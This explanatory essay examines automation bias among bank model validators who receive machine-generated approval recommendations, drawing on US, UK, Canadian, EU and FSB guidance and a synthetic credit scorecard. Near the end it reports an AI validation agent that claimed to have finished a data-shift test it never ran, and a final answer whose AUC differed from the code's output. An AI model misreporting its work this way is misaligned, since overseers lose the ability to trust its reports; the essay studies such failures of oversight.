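# Automation Bias Among Bank Model Validators Who Receive Machine-Generated Approval Recommendations

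## What model validators do and what automation bias is

Model validators are specialists who test the quantitative models that banks use to grant loans, set aside capital and measure risk. They work independently of a model's developers and judge whether and how the bank may use the model. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) explains that this work is needed because a model can contain an error, or people can use a sound model for a purpose it does not fit.

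Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own checking and judgement. Psychologists working with NASA studied it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. It now matters to model validation because AI tools can run the tests, draft the validation report and recommend whether to approve the model. A validator who sees a recommendation to approve may challenge the model less than they would have without it.

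### One scorecard, from submission to monitoring

Take a model that estimates the probability that a borrower will default, that is, fail to repay as agreed. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, built a small synthetic one, with planted flaws, as a test bed for AI tools. It is simple enough to follow by hand. The model uses one fact about borrowers, their utilisation, meaning the share of their credit limit that they have drawn. It sorts them into three bins, split at 30% and 80%, gives each bin a weight W, and computes the probability of default (PD):

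z = −2.0 − 0.8 × W

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weight is the logarithm of a ratio: the share of good borrowers who fall in the bin, divided by the share of defaulters who do. In the top bin it is −0.4, because defaulters are over-represented there. That gives z = −1.68 and a PD of about 15.7%. Another formula turns the PD into a score on which every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. The bank lends at scores of 550 or above, which means a PD of roughly 10% or less. Someone using 90% of their limit scores 536, so the bank declines the application.

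Real scorecards have many more inputs, but validators review them in much the same way. The developers submit the model with its data, its documentation and their own test results. Validators usually start with the design, asking whether the data are complete, whether this kind of model suits the purpose and whether its assumptions hold. Some of the checks that Sudjianto and Zhang list are simple, such as looking for missing incomes or impossible credit scores. Others take more work, such as comparing the model with simpler and more complex ones to see whether its complexity improves accuracy.

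Design review also means noticing missing evidence. In one variant of the synthetic scorecard, the developers' study of a district variable counts borrowers by district but does not break the districts down by group or show how the variable changes who gets a loan. No automated test in Ahmadi Achachlouei's set-up fails on that file, so a person has to notice the gap.

Next comes replication. Validators rebuild the model from its written specification and compare the result with the version the bank will actually run. In another variant, the deployed version has a weight of +0.7 in the top bin where the specification has −0.4. The PD for our borrower at 90% drops to about 7.2%, the score rises to 561, and a decline becomes an acceptance. A subtler variant puts a borrower at exactly 80% utilisation into the middle bin instead of the top one. This understates the PD by 4.6 percentage points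 and lifts the score by 11.5 points, yet both versions still decline the loan, so a validator who compares only the decisions will find nothing wrong. (Sudjianto and Zhang use "replication" more broadly, for rebuilding the model on fresh samples of data to see whether its results hold up.)

Validators then compare predictions with outcomes, which bankers call backtesting. Adding up the probabilities of default (PDs) in a group of borrowers gives the expected number of defaults, so 200 borrowers with a PD of 10% each have an expected total of 20. In one variant, a group labelled segment B has 45 defaults against 20 expected, while the developers describe the calibration as acceptable in their note. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would have a standard deviation of at most about 4.5, so 45 would be more than five standard deviations above the expected number.

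But borrowers do not default independently. A recession hits many of them at once, and bad years tend to follow bad years. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, measured how this dependence affects tests of EU banks' PDs for small and medium-sized companies. Under the standard binomial test, which assumes independence, 16.7% of the lending was in rating grades whose PDs looked too low. When they allowed for both kinds of dependence, the figure fell to about 3%. They add that a failed test in one grade does not show that the whole model is imprudent, and that a single year is weak evidence because regulatory PDs aim at a long-run average. A gap as wide as the one in segment B would probably worry a validator under either assumption. Still, even this most mechanical step requires some judgment, and a tool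 that turns a default count into a verdict relies on an assumption about dependence, whether or not the validator can see it.

Each defect or limitation that validators document is a finding. For the scorecard, one finding might record the wrong weight in the deployed version and another the excess defaults in segment B. The findings go into a validation report, which senior management uses to decide on repairs. The European Banking Authority's *Consultation paper on the supervisory handbook* (2022) gives examples of what validators may recommend: redeveloping the model, recalibrating it, or adding a margin of conservatism, which is a deliberate upward allowance for error. That paper was the draft of its *Supervisory handbook for the validation of internal ratings based systems* (2023). Under the draft, validators may make such recommendations but should not advise developers on how to fix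 a defect, so that they stay independent and critical when they review the changed model.

Validators approve the model, approve it with conditions or reject it. A condition might bar the bank from using the scorecard for segment B until the developers have recalibrated it. Other people then rely on the validators' verdict. The European Central Bank (ECB) describes the validators' review as supervisors' first point of reference when deciding whether to approve a bank's internal models for capital purposes.

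Once a model passes validation, the bank puts it into use and monitors it. Customers and markets change, so a scorecard that fitted last year's borrowers may need a manual correction or a rebuild. Validators may also learn from monitoring that they missed something, though usually late. If they miss the +0.7 weight, the bank lends to people it meant to turn away, and the losses appear months or years later, mixed with the effects of everything else that has happened to borrowers since.

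### Three lines of defence and effective challenge

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence, as described in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) of the Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors. The first line is the business that takes and owns the risk, which for a model means its developers and the staff who use it. Validators belong to the second line, independent risk control. The third line is internal audit, which checks that the validators have enough staff, follow their own policy and are independent of the developers. Auditors do not normally repeat the validators' tests.

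In practice, the division between developers and validators is less clear. In the EU, the unit that develops a bank's credit models is called the credit risk control unit. The EBA's draft permits three arrangements. Under the strictest, large and complex banks should have separate units that report to different senior managers. Under the least strict, developers and validators may share a unit as long as they are different people.

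The second line's job is to provide effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the three US banking agencies issued in April 2026, uses the term in much this sense. A validator who cannot read the code or whom everybody ignores does not provide effective challenge, whatever their other strengths.

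The EBA's draft gives two reasons for keeping validators apart from developers. Validators have less incentive to disguise a model's weaknesses, and they bring a fresh view. A machine-generated verdict gives them no new incentive to hide anything, but it can spoil the fresh view even when validators remain formally separate from developers. The verdict may also repeat the developers' opinion, because an AI tool that reviews the scorecard reads the developers' notes, including the one that describes segment B's calibration as acceptable. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote a simple scripted reviewer that adopts whatever the developers have written, and it endorsed all three of their false statements. Because this was a script and not a real AI system, it shows one way the developers' view could reach validators as the tool's own, but not how often this happens.

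### Test results, drafted reports and approval recommendations

AI can help validators in several ways, and they leave very different amounts of the judgement to the human.

The most limited kind of help is automated test results without a verdict. The PiML toolbox, which Sudjianto and Zhang mention, is a suite of diagnostic tools of this kind. For the scorecard, validators would get a table of expected and observed defaults, or a list of inputs on which the deployed version departs from the specification, and would decide for themselves what the results mean. But somebody chose the tests, and the results cover only what those tests check. Ahmadi Achachlouei's workflow ran 40 inputs through the scorecard and found the wrong weight at once, but at first it had no check on calibration by segment, so its record did not flag segment B.

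An AI system can go further and draft the report, writing up the evidence and proposing and explaining findings for the validator to edit. The draft contains no conclusion about approval, but it determines what the validator reads first and how serious each problem sounds. An editor is more likely to correct the existing text than to add what is missing, and a draft with two well-argued findings may look complete when there should have been three.

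An approval recommendation is a machine-generated verdict on the submitted model, usually with reasons. For the scorecard, it might propose approval because the deployed version matches the specification and the calibration is acceptable overall, on the condition that segment B is reviewed again in twelve months. A fuller recommendation would also list the tests behind the verdict and grade the findings by severity. Unlike the other forms of help, a recommendation already answers the question the bank pays the validator to answer, so the validator can finish the job by agreeing.

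In the workflow that Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes, an AI agent may put forward claims, requests for evidence and further tests, but it may not set the severity of a finding, close a finding or approve a model. This division is sensible, though the workflow is largely a proposal and no AI agent has yet worked within it. In practice, an AI's output can also imply approval without stating it, as when a test result is marked with a green light or every paragraph of a draft is reassuring.

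### Automation bias and justified reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, and notes that people may favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake, and the scorecard can illustrate both.

A commission error is following wrong machine advice. Suppose the tool recommends approval and repeats the developers' calibration claim as one of its reasons. The validator accepts that reason and approves the model without opening the table in the file that shows 45 defaults against 20. A commission error can also hold up a sound model. Ahmadi Achachlouei planted harmless differences in the scorecard, such as equivalent ways of encoding the same rule. A validator would make this error by accepting a tool's report that one of them is a defect.

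An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the recommendation discusses calibration at length but doesn't mention the weights in the deployed version. The validator spends the week on calibration, and the +0.7 weight goes into production. In validation the two errors often overlap, since an "approve" that doesn't mention a flaw is both bad advice and a missing warning. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the machine's output contained a false statement that the validator could have checked or didn't address the matter at all.

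Experience gives only limited protection against complacency, which is reduced attention to work that a machine also monitors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency affects experts as well as novices when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. This gives some reason for concern about bank validators, who are experts working on several files at once, but the finding is about attention to automated systems in general, not the review of written submissions.

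Reliance is not a fault in itself. If a tool has correctly run 40 inputs through the scorecard, a validator uses time well by not redoing them by hand, and overruling a correct finding to prove a point would be bad validation. Reliance becomes bias when it goes further than the reasons for it justify, as when the validator would have agreed with any recommendation or does not look at evidence that would have changed the verdict. A single agreement therefore shows very little about whether a validator is biased, because one who checked everything and one who checked nothing will both sign the same correct recommendation.

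*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, suggests that people make errors with automation because they fail to check other sources, not because they check them and then discount what they find. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. On average the students did not favour the computer, and they mostly went with whichever source was more often right. Validation differs greatly from this exercise, perhaps most importantly because a validator seldom knows how often the tool is right. Even a figure for the tool as a whole would not help much, because software that is excellent at catching a wrong weight may be poor at detecting a missing study.

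### Two questions about the combined review

An approval recommendation could undermine a validator's challenge to a model in two ways. The validator and the machine together might catch fewer flaws than the validator would alone, or the validator might stop adding a judgement of their own. Either can happen without the other, though the two are easily confused.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid gave no warning of six events and wrong instructions on six more, and the students knew that it could err while the gauges could not. Of the six events without a warning, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average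 of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid's help on the 88 events it got right outweighed these errors. The students had seconds to respond while keeping up a tracking task, whereas a validator has days or weeks and a file to consult, so these error rates should not be applied to validators. Validators could still show the same pattern, performing better overall while becoming much worse at catching what the machine misses.

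The variants of the synthetic scorecard contain five flaws, three of which the automated tests already expose. Ahmadi Achachlouei scripted a "parrot" that adds nothing and only restates the test results. By an ordinary count, it finds three of the five flaws. Adding an automated check for calibration by segment to the workflow raised its count to four, although the parrot itself had not changed. A validator who signs whatever the tool lists would leave the same kind of record. A bank's detection figures could therefore improve with every software upgrade while its validators contributed no judgement of their own.

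Conversely, validators may seriously question every recommendation and end up rejecting correct findings. They would be exercising independent judgement, but the bank would catch fewer flaws than if they had simply agreed with the machine.

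## What supervisors ask of challenge and of human review

Supervisors' guidance on model risk describes how experts should challenge a model, and their newer guidance on AI describes how people should oversee a machine. A validator who receives an approval recommendation from an AI tool has to do both at once, but supervisors have mostly written about the two separately. These documents are evidence of what supervisors expect, but only surveys and case reports can show what validators do.

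### Effective challenge in 2011 and in 2026

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, which was the main US guidance on model risk for fifteen years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Effective challenge is central to both versions, but the agencies define it differently in each.

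| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Technical knowledge and modelling skill | Enough expertise for a critical and objective challenge |
| Independence | Separation from development, which strengthens the incentive to challenge | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Standing | Formal authority, stature in the bank and support from senior managers | Enough standing and influence to bring about any change |
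| Incentives | Part of the definition, with pay and culture as supports | Outside the definition; an example of a possible conflict of interest |

The most important change here is that independence replaced incentives in the agencies' 2026 definition of effective challenge. In 2011 the agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and they treated independence largely as a way to get the incentives right. In 2026 they mention incentives only under governance, where they say that development and validation groups may have conflicting ones.

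Independence from the developers gives a validator no particular reason to doubt a tool. Suppose a validator has a dozen scorecards to review in a quarter, each with a well-argued recommendation to approve. The validator didn't help build them and reports to a different manager from the developers. But agreeing takes an hour and checking takes a week, so if the bank rewards only the number of completed reviews, the validator has a strong motive to agree. The 2011 wording on pay and culture touches on this problem, at least indirectly. Neither version mentions that a validator might also need independence from the validation tool.

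Both versions treat standing as something the bank gives a validator, but some of it probably comes from having done the analysis. Developers often dispute findings, and a validator who has worked through the evidence can defend them. One who took the findings from a machine may not be able to, however senior they are.

### Rigour, size and legal force

The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. SR 11-7 already advised banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. It let developers do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviewed that work critically and added its own checks. The European Banking Authority's draft handbook puts more weight on structure, with separate units for large and complex banks.

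When assessing automation bias, it is better to look at rigour than at the organisation chart, which does not show whether anyone opened the table for segment B. But rigour is also much harder to inspect. An AI tool can produce a long report that documents every test and explains every conclusion, and an examiner may take this for a rigorous review. The examiner cannot tell from the report alone whether a person looked for anything the tool had left out.

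SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner who found validators signing whatever a tool proposed could not object merely because effective challenge was missing, and would have to argue that the practice was unsafe or unsound.

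The guidance's wording is correspondingly mild. Most sentences describe what "sound practice" involves or what banks generally do. The word "should" appears once, in the footnote about AI tools.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that has unusually many or complex models, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. Smaller banks generally have fewer specialists to review models, so they may have the strongest reason to rely on a machine's recommendation, but the guidance mostly leaves them out. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, withdrew the model risk booklet in the agency's handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

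Within a bank, the expected rigour depends on a model's materiality, which the agencies define by its exposure (how much its output affects the bank's decisions, measured for instance by the size of the portfolio) and its purpose (what the bank uses it for). A scorecard that decides most of a bank's consumer lending calls for a thorough review. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may be enough to identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

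### Footnote 3 and the missing rules for the tool

In footnote 3, which contains the single "should", the agencies describe generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) as novel and rapidly evolving, and exclude both from the guidance. They say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool outside the guidance. The principles do apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

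Oddly, the guidance covers the scorecard but not some of the tools a validator might use to check it. The scorecard is covered because it is a statistical model, and a machine-learning model that replaced it to predict default would be covered too. The guidance excludes a large language model that the validator uses to read the developers' file, draft the report and recommend approval, because that tool is generative AI. It also excludes a simple script that runs 40 test inputs through the scorecard, because the script is rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it.

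The boundary depends on the type of technology, regardless of how much the tool influences the verdict. A bank could train a conventional classifier on past submissions to estimate the probability that a new model has a serious flaw. That classifier would probably count as a model, so the bank would have reason to validate it. A language model that gave the same advice with persuasive reasons would not count, even though a validator may well find its advice harder to question.

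The agencies exclude generative AI from the guidance, but a review of the scorecard is still a validation of a covered model, and still calls for effective challenge, even when generative AI did most of the work. The guidance sets no expectations for the tool itself, including which flaws the bank should test it for, how often it may wrongly recommend approval, or what validators need to know about its weaknesses. Without that information, a validator can hardly judge how much reliance on the tool is justified.

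In its April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. That description is broad enough to include validation tools but does not mention them specifically. Such a request only gathers comments, so it would not bring the tools under SR 26-2. Banks would have to rely on their own governance until the agencies wrote something further.

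### Meaningful and nominal oversight

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, writes more directly about the person who reviews a machine's output. It published a consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and the final report on 15 October. The tenth of the report's twelve practices concerns human oversight.

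In the draft, the FSB calls oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It contrasts this with oversight that is nominal or a box-ticking exercise. Ability and authority correspond closely to competence and standing in US guidance, but the US agencies have just removed incentive from their definition.

The FSB also names automation bias and proposes to prevent it by giving reviewers a reason to be thorough, for example through performance metrics that reward the quality of oversight decisions. For validators, that would mean paying and promoting people for good judgement about recommendations instead of for the number of reports they complete. The draft gives no method for measuring this quality, which is difficult in validation because losses from a missed flaw come late and most correct approvals look uneventful whether or not anyone checked.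 Counting disagreements with the tool would be easier, but it would encourage validators to disagree for the sake of it.

The draft also includes measures on the tool's design. Staff should be able to assess its output and understand its limitations. The tool might give a confidence score with each output or request human feedback in certain situations. Banks would also track when people override the tool and use the pattern to improve the tool and its oversight. A confidence score could help a validator decide where to look first, but it will not help with omissions such as the missing district study, because the score doesn't cover evidence the tool never considered.

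The draft lists several forms of oversight, which would give a validator very different roles. Under "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a person approves every decision, which the FSB considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. A validator who signs off on each approval recommendation would fit this form. Under "human-on-the-loop" oversight, people step in only periodically or when necessary, for example when the output has a low confidence score. In validation, some models would then pass on the machine's recommendation alone, and the validator would see only those the tool had marked as doubtful. "AI-in-the-loop" uses AI to support people who keep control, for example when staff respond to automated alerts. This is closer to a validator receiving a list of failed tests and deciding alone whether to approve the model.

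The FSB suggests investigating when people consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without modification, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also suggests investigating when people override an agent so often, or in such a way, that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong aims. Investigation is the right response to a run of approvals because the run alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If a tool were right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, a validator who caught every error would still agree with 40 recommendations in a row about 45% of the time. Distinguishing that validator from a careless one requires evidence beyond the approval rate.

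The FSB also suggests that banks monitor and document an agent's intermediate steps, including its reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome. For validation, this may be the most useful of its suggestions about agents. The FSB's main concern here is that an agent might access data it should not use. But a validator who reads the same log could also see that the tool had never opened the table for segment B, or had taken its statement about calibration from the developers' note, and would know where to start checking.

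The FSB also advises banks that buy AI from outside providers to consider whether the provider designed the product for meaningful oversight, and how much human oversight the provider exercises when it releases a new version. An update could change what a validation tool catches. A validator who had learned over a year of use that the tool was reliable on coding errors but poor on missing evidence might then be relying on outdated knowledge.

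### What the FSB changed in October

The final report, DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), is voluntary, like the draft. It describes itself as a flexible framework that institutions can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk. The revisions since June cover agentic AI, documentation, transparency and risks from outside providers. Human oversight is still the tenth practice. The report also lists staff deskilling as a risk of AI. In validation, deskilling would gradually weaken the competence that effective challenge depends on, even if every validator stayed independent and well regarded.

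According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now recommends more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A bank could base such a trigger on materiality, requiring a validator's approval before a tool could close the review of a major lending model. This would ensure that a person makes the decision, but not that they make it carefully.

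The FSB also dropped the June draft's recommendation that banks adapt their staff controls to AI agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It now advises firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is a sensible change for validation. A senior validator can infer a good deal about a junior colleague's work from a sample, since someone who handles a difficult calibration test well will probably also notice a missing study. The same inference is riskier with a machine, which may do the difficult part perfectly and miss something a trainee would have seen.

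The suggestion to investigate rubber-stamping appeared in the draft's passage on generative and agentic AI, the area that the FSB revised most visibly, so its final wording may differ from June's. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, predicted that the practices would probably influence supervisors although they are not binding. If so, examiners may ask validators about meaningful oversight as the FSB describes it before that description appears in any rule.

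### Britain, Canada and the European Union

The UK's main text is supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, published in May 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. One of its five principles calls for validation that provides ongoing, independent and effective challenge. Banks must also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole.

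Under the US guidance, SR 26-2, a model produces quantitative estimates. The UK definition, in SS1/23, also allows for qualitative inputs and outputs, so it could plausibly include a language model that reads a validation file and returns a verdict in prose. A UK bank that read the definition this way would have to validate the tool, which would give its validators evidence about the tool's weak spots. Footnote 3 leaves that evidence to each US bank's discretion.

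Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. It is therefore much harder for a Canadian bank than for a US one to argue that a generative validation tool is not a model. How much testing the tool needs would still depend on the risk the bank assigns to it.

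Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act refers explicitly to automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

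Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so a bank has to check which date now applies. Under either date, Article 14 probably does not cover the validator's tool. The Act lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. A consumer scorecard may be such a system, but a tool that reviews the scorecard evaluates a model, not a person. Article 14's safeguards against automation bias would then cover the loan officer who reads a score but not the validator who reads a recommendation to approve the model behind it.

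Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias offers modest protection. The students in Linda Skitka's study knew that their automated aid could be wrong but, under time pressure, still followed most of its wrong instructions. Warning validators about the bias in a training course is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### Green's objection and the regulators' reply

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes the assumption in all of these texts that a competent person with enough authority can oversee a machine. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared their requirements with research on how people use such tools. The research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms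 look acceptable, create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process.

Green was writing about government decisions, and validators are better placed to oversee an algorithm than many officials who use one. They are technical specialists, they usually have days or weeks for a review, and their job is to find fault. These are reasons to expect better oversight, but they don't show that it happens. Green's test would require a bank to show that its validators catch the flaws its tool misses before relying on them to do so. None of the documents on model risk makes this a condition for using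 a validation tool. The FSB's draft comes closest, since it would have banks assess whether their human overseers are effective.

Some regulators seem to share part of Green's doubt. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. The FSB similarly wrote in its draft that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the active monitoring.

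This reply answers Green's complaint about blame better than the other one. If the bank and its senior managers must answer for a bad model, they cannot so easily blame the validator who signed last. They also have a reason to find out whether the tool and validator work well together, which is close to what Green wants from institutions. But accountability does not help anyone notice the wrong weight in the deployed scorecard. It relies on fear of consequences, and a manager may have changed jobs before the first losses appear.

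The FSB also still recommends human approval, and its October report strengthened those recommendations for higher-risk uses. It seems to accept that some actions need no human approval, but to require that a person approve the most consequential ones and that someone be accountable for all of them. That is reasonable, though it relies most on human judgement where errors of judgement would do the most harm.

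### Whether adopting a verdict can count as challenge

There is a good case that a validator who adopts a machine's recommendation can satisfy these texts, since none of them forbids it. Under SR 26-2, validation is judged by the rigour of the review, and a tool may run more tests than a person would, and run them more consistently. The guidance also allows banks to use external resources, provided that they oversee the work properly. SR 11-7 went further and let validators build on work by the developers, who have a stake in approval. Building on the work of a tool with no such stake seems no worse. If a bank may simply monitor an immaterial model, a machine's recommendation with a quick human signature is already more than the US agencies expect for that model.

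The case against counting a validator's sign-off on a tool's recommendation as effective challenge rests on the US guidance, which defines such challenge as critical analysis by "individuals". A validator who would have signed any recommendation has performed no analysis, however good the tool's was. The validator's independence is also doubtful if the tool based its assessment of the scorecard on the developers' notes. In the FSB's terms, such oversight is nominal, because the validator had the authority to intervene but either did not use the ability to do so or lacked the incentive.

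For a material model, the case against is stronger if "adopts" means signing without examination. The comparison with developers' work supports that case, because SR 11-7 required an independent party to review the work critically and do something more. The agencies have withdrawn that text, but the requirement is still a good test for machine recommendations. For the scorecard, a validator would meet it by tracing the calibration claim to its source, opening the table for segment B and looking for evidence the tool had not considered, such as the missing breakdown by district. A validator who then agreed with the machine would be making their own judgement.

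A supervisor would have trouble verifying any of this. The passage on documentation in the Federal Reserve's guidance mentions tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions, but not recording what the validator had concluded before seeing the machine-generated approval recommendation.

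## What surveys and case reports show about validation in banks

Supervisors have written far more about how validators should challenge a model than anyone has published about how validators actually do it. The evidence on AI in validation consists of a few surveys, some bankers' remarks and a detailed description of one research system, and much of it comes from companies with products or services to sell. Banks seem to have automated many tests and parts of reports, and to be starting to add AI. No bank in these accounts reports giving its validators a machine-generated approval recommendation.

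### Automated tests and first drafts

The broadest figures come from McKinsey's 2026 survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, reported in *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*. The number of validations had risen by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation in the year ahead. Supervisors have widened their definitions of a model, and generative AI lets many more employees build something that qualifies as one. To cope, some banks revalidate lower-risk models only when something triggers a review, instead of on a fixed schedule.

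McKinsey also writes that automation can cut validation time by 30 to 50%, and that AI could save more time by interpreting test results or checking files for completeness. The 30 to 50% figure is McKinsey's own claim, not a saving the surveyed banks reported, and McKinsey sells services to banks that want to automate. McKinsey does not report how many flaws validators catch before and after automation, so the saving could come from faster work, less thorough work or both.

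McKinsey also reports from the survey that 18% of European banks have standards for validating generative AI models and 4% have built dedicated tools for it. These figures cover banks that check generative AI, not banks that use it to check a scorecard. They may also represent only a few banks. Every percentage McKinsey gives for banks' work on generative AI is a rounded multiple of 1/28, so the sample could be 28 banks, with the 4% being a single bank, although larger samples would also fit.

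Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK, described one bank's practice in *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article about a conference discussion (MRM is model risk management). Over 18 to 24 months, the bank automated information gathering and built a pipeline for each type of model. The pipelines now produce a first draft of the validation report, which lists the data to examine and the tests to run. Ancira said this gives validators room to think about the business context and challenge assumptions more effectively.

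Santander's draft is closer to a work plan than to a verdict. Traditional automation produces it, and Ancira said the bank was only "starting to think about" how to embed AI. But even a work plan affects what validators find. A validator who followed a plan that didn't include testing calibration by segment would miss a problem like segment B's.

The other speaker, Carlos Diaz of McKinsey, described a workflow in which AI agents would do much more. They would propose a plan for the validator's approval, assemble and run the tests, and write first drafts of the documents. The validator would then review and approve the report, with agents helping to check its quality. Diaz did not mention approval recommendations, but a validation report normally ends with a conclusion about the model, so an agent that drafted the whole report would also draft that conclusion. Diaz also said that many banks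 report 20–30% faster turnaround from traditional automation. This is less than the 30–50% in McKinsey's article, though that figure refers to working time, which is not quite the same as turnaround.

Ancira warned against using exactly the same tools in both lines of defence, comparing it to having one analyst do first-line and second-line work. The danger is real because a tool that fails to detect missing evidence when it helps build a scorecard will probably fail again in the review. Ancira also hoped that validation agents might one day advise developers, which is hard to reconcile with the European Banking Authority's draft rule against validators advising on repairs.

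It is hard to tell how typical Santander UK is. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to be skeptical of claims of AI adoption because the term has no clear definition and there is no agreed way to measure the return. For example, a bank could truthfully say that it uses AI in validation if one validator had used a chatbot to edit a paragraph.

### A crew of agents as validators

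There is more detail on what AI agents could do in a validator's place. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, built one team of agents to develop models and another to review them. All three worked at Discover Financial Services, a US credit card company, but they used only public data and wrote on their own behalf, not the company's.

A human expert directs the reviewing team and decides which agent to run next. One agent compares the developers' documentation with a modelling guide. Another retrains the model with the same settings to see whether the results hold. A third assesses conceptual soundness, mainly by ranking the inputs by their influence on the predictions, and a fourth distorts the data to see how the model performs. A fifth writes the documentation, and a "judge" agent reviews the others' work.

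Okpala and colleagues ran the system on three datasets, covering card fraud, card approvals and a portfolio of 32,581 loans. They published a log of the review for the loan portfolio. The documentation agent reported that the developers had closely followed the guide, which was AI-generated for illustration. The replication agent's first attempt crashed, and the human had to specify which software library to load. The replication then reached an accuracy of 93.36%, against 93.42% for the original model.

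The agent that distorted the data reported that it had completed its task, but it had never run the model on the distorted data. The human noticed the missing output, read the code and told the agent to try again. This time it found a serious weakness. When the inputs shifted, accuracy fell to about 79%, and precision, the share of predicted defaulters who defaulted, fell from 97% to 52%.

So two of the four tasks needed a human correction, and both problems were easy to spot, since one produced an error message and the other produced nothing. A less obvious discrepancy remains in the published log's figures for AUC, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). For the shifted data, the code's output gives an AUC of 0.77, but the agent's final answer gives 0.82. Okpala and colleagues write that they checked every output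 and found the results consistent and accurate. They may have introduced the mismatch when preparing the log for publication, and it makes little difference to the result. Still, a validator who read only the agent's summary could not notice it.

The agents also did not raise questions that an experienced validator would probably ask. Two of the four most influential inputs in the loan model were the loan's grade and its interest rate. A lender normally sets both after judging the borrower's risk, so the model may partly be repeating an earlier credit decision. The soundness agent reported no problem with this and cited the ranking as evidence that the model complied with standard practice.

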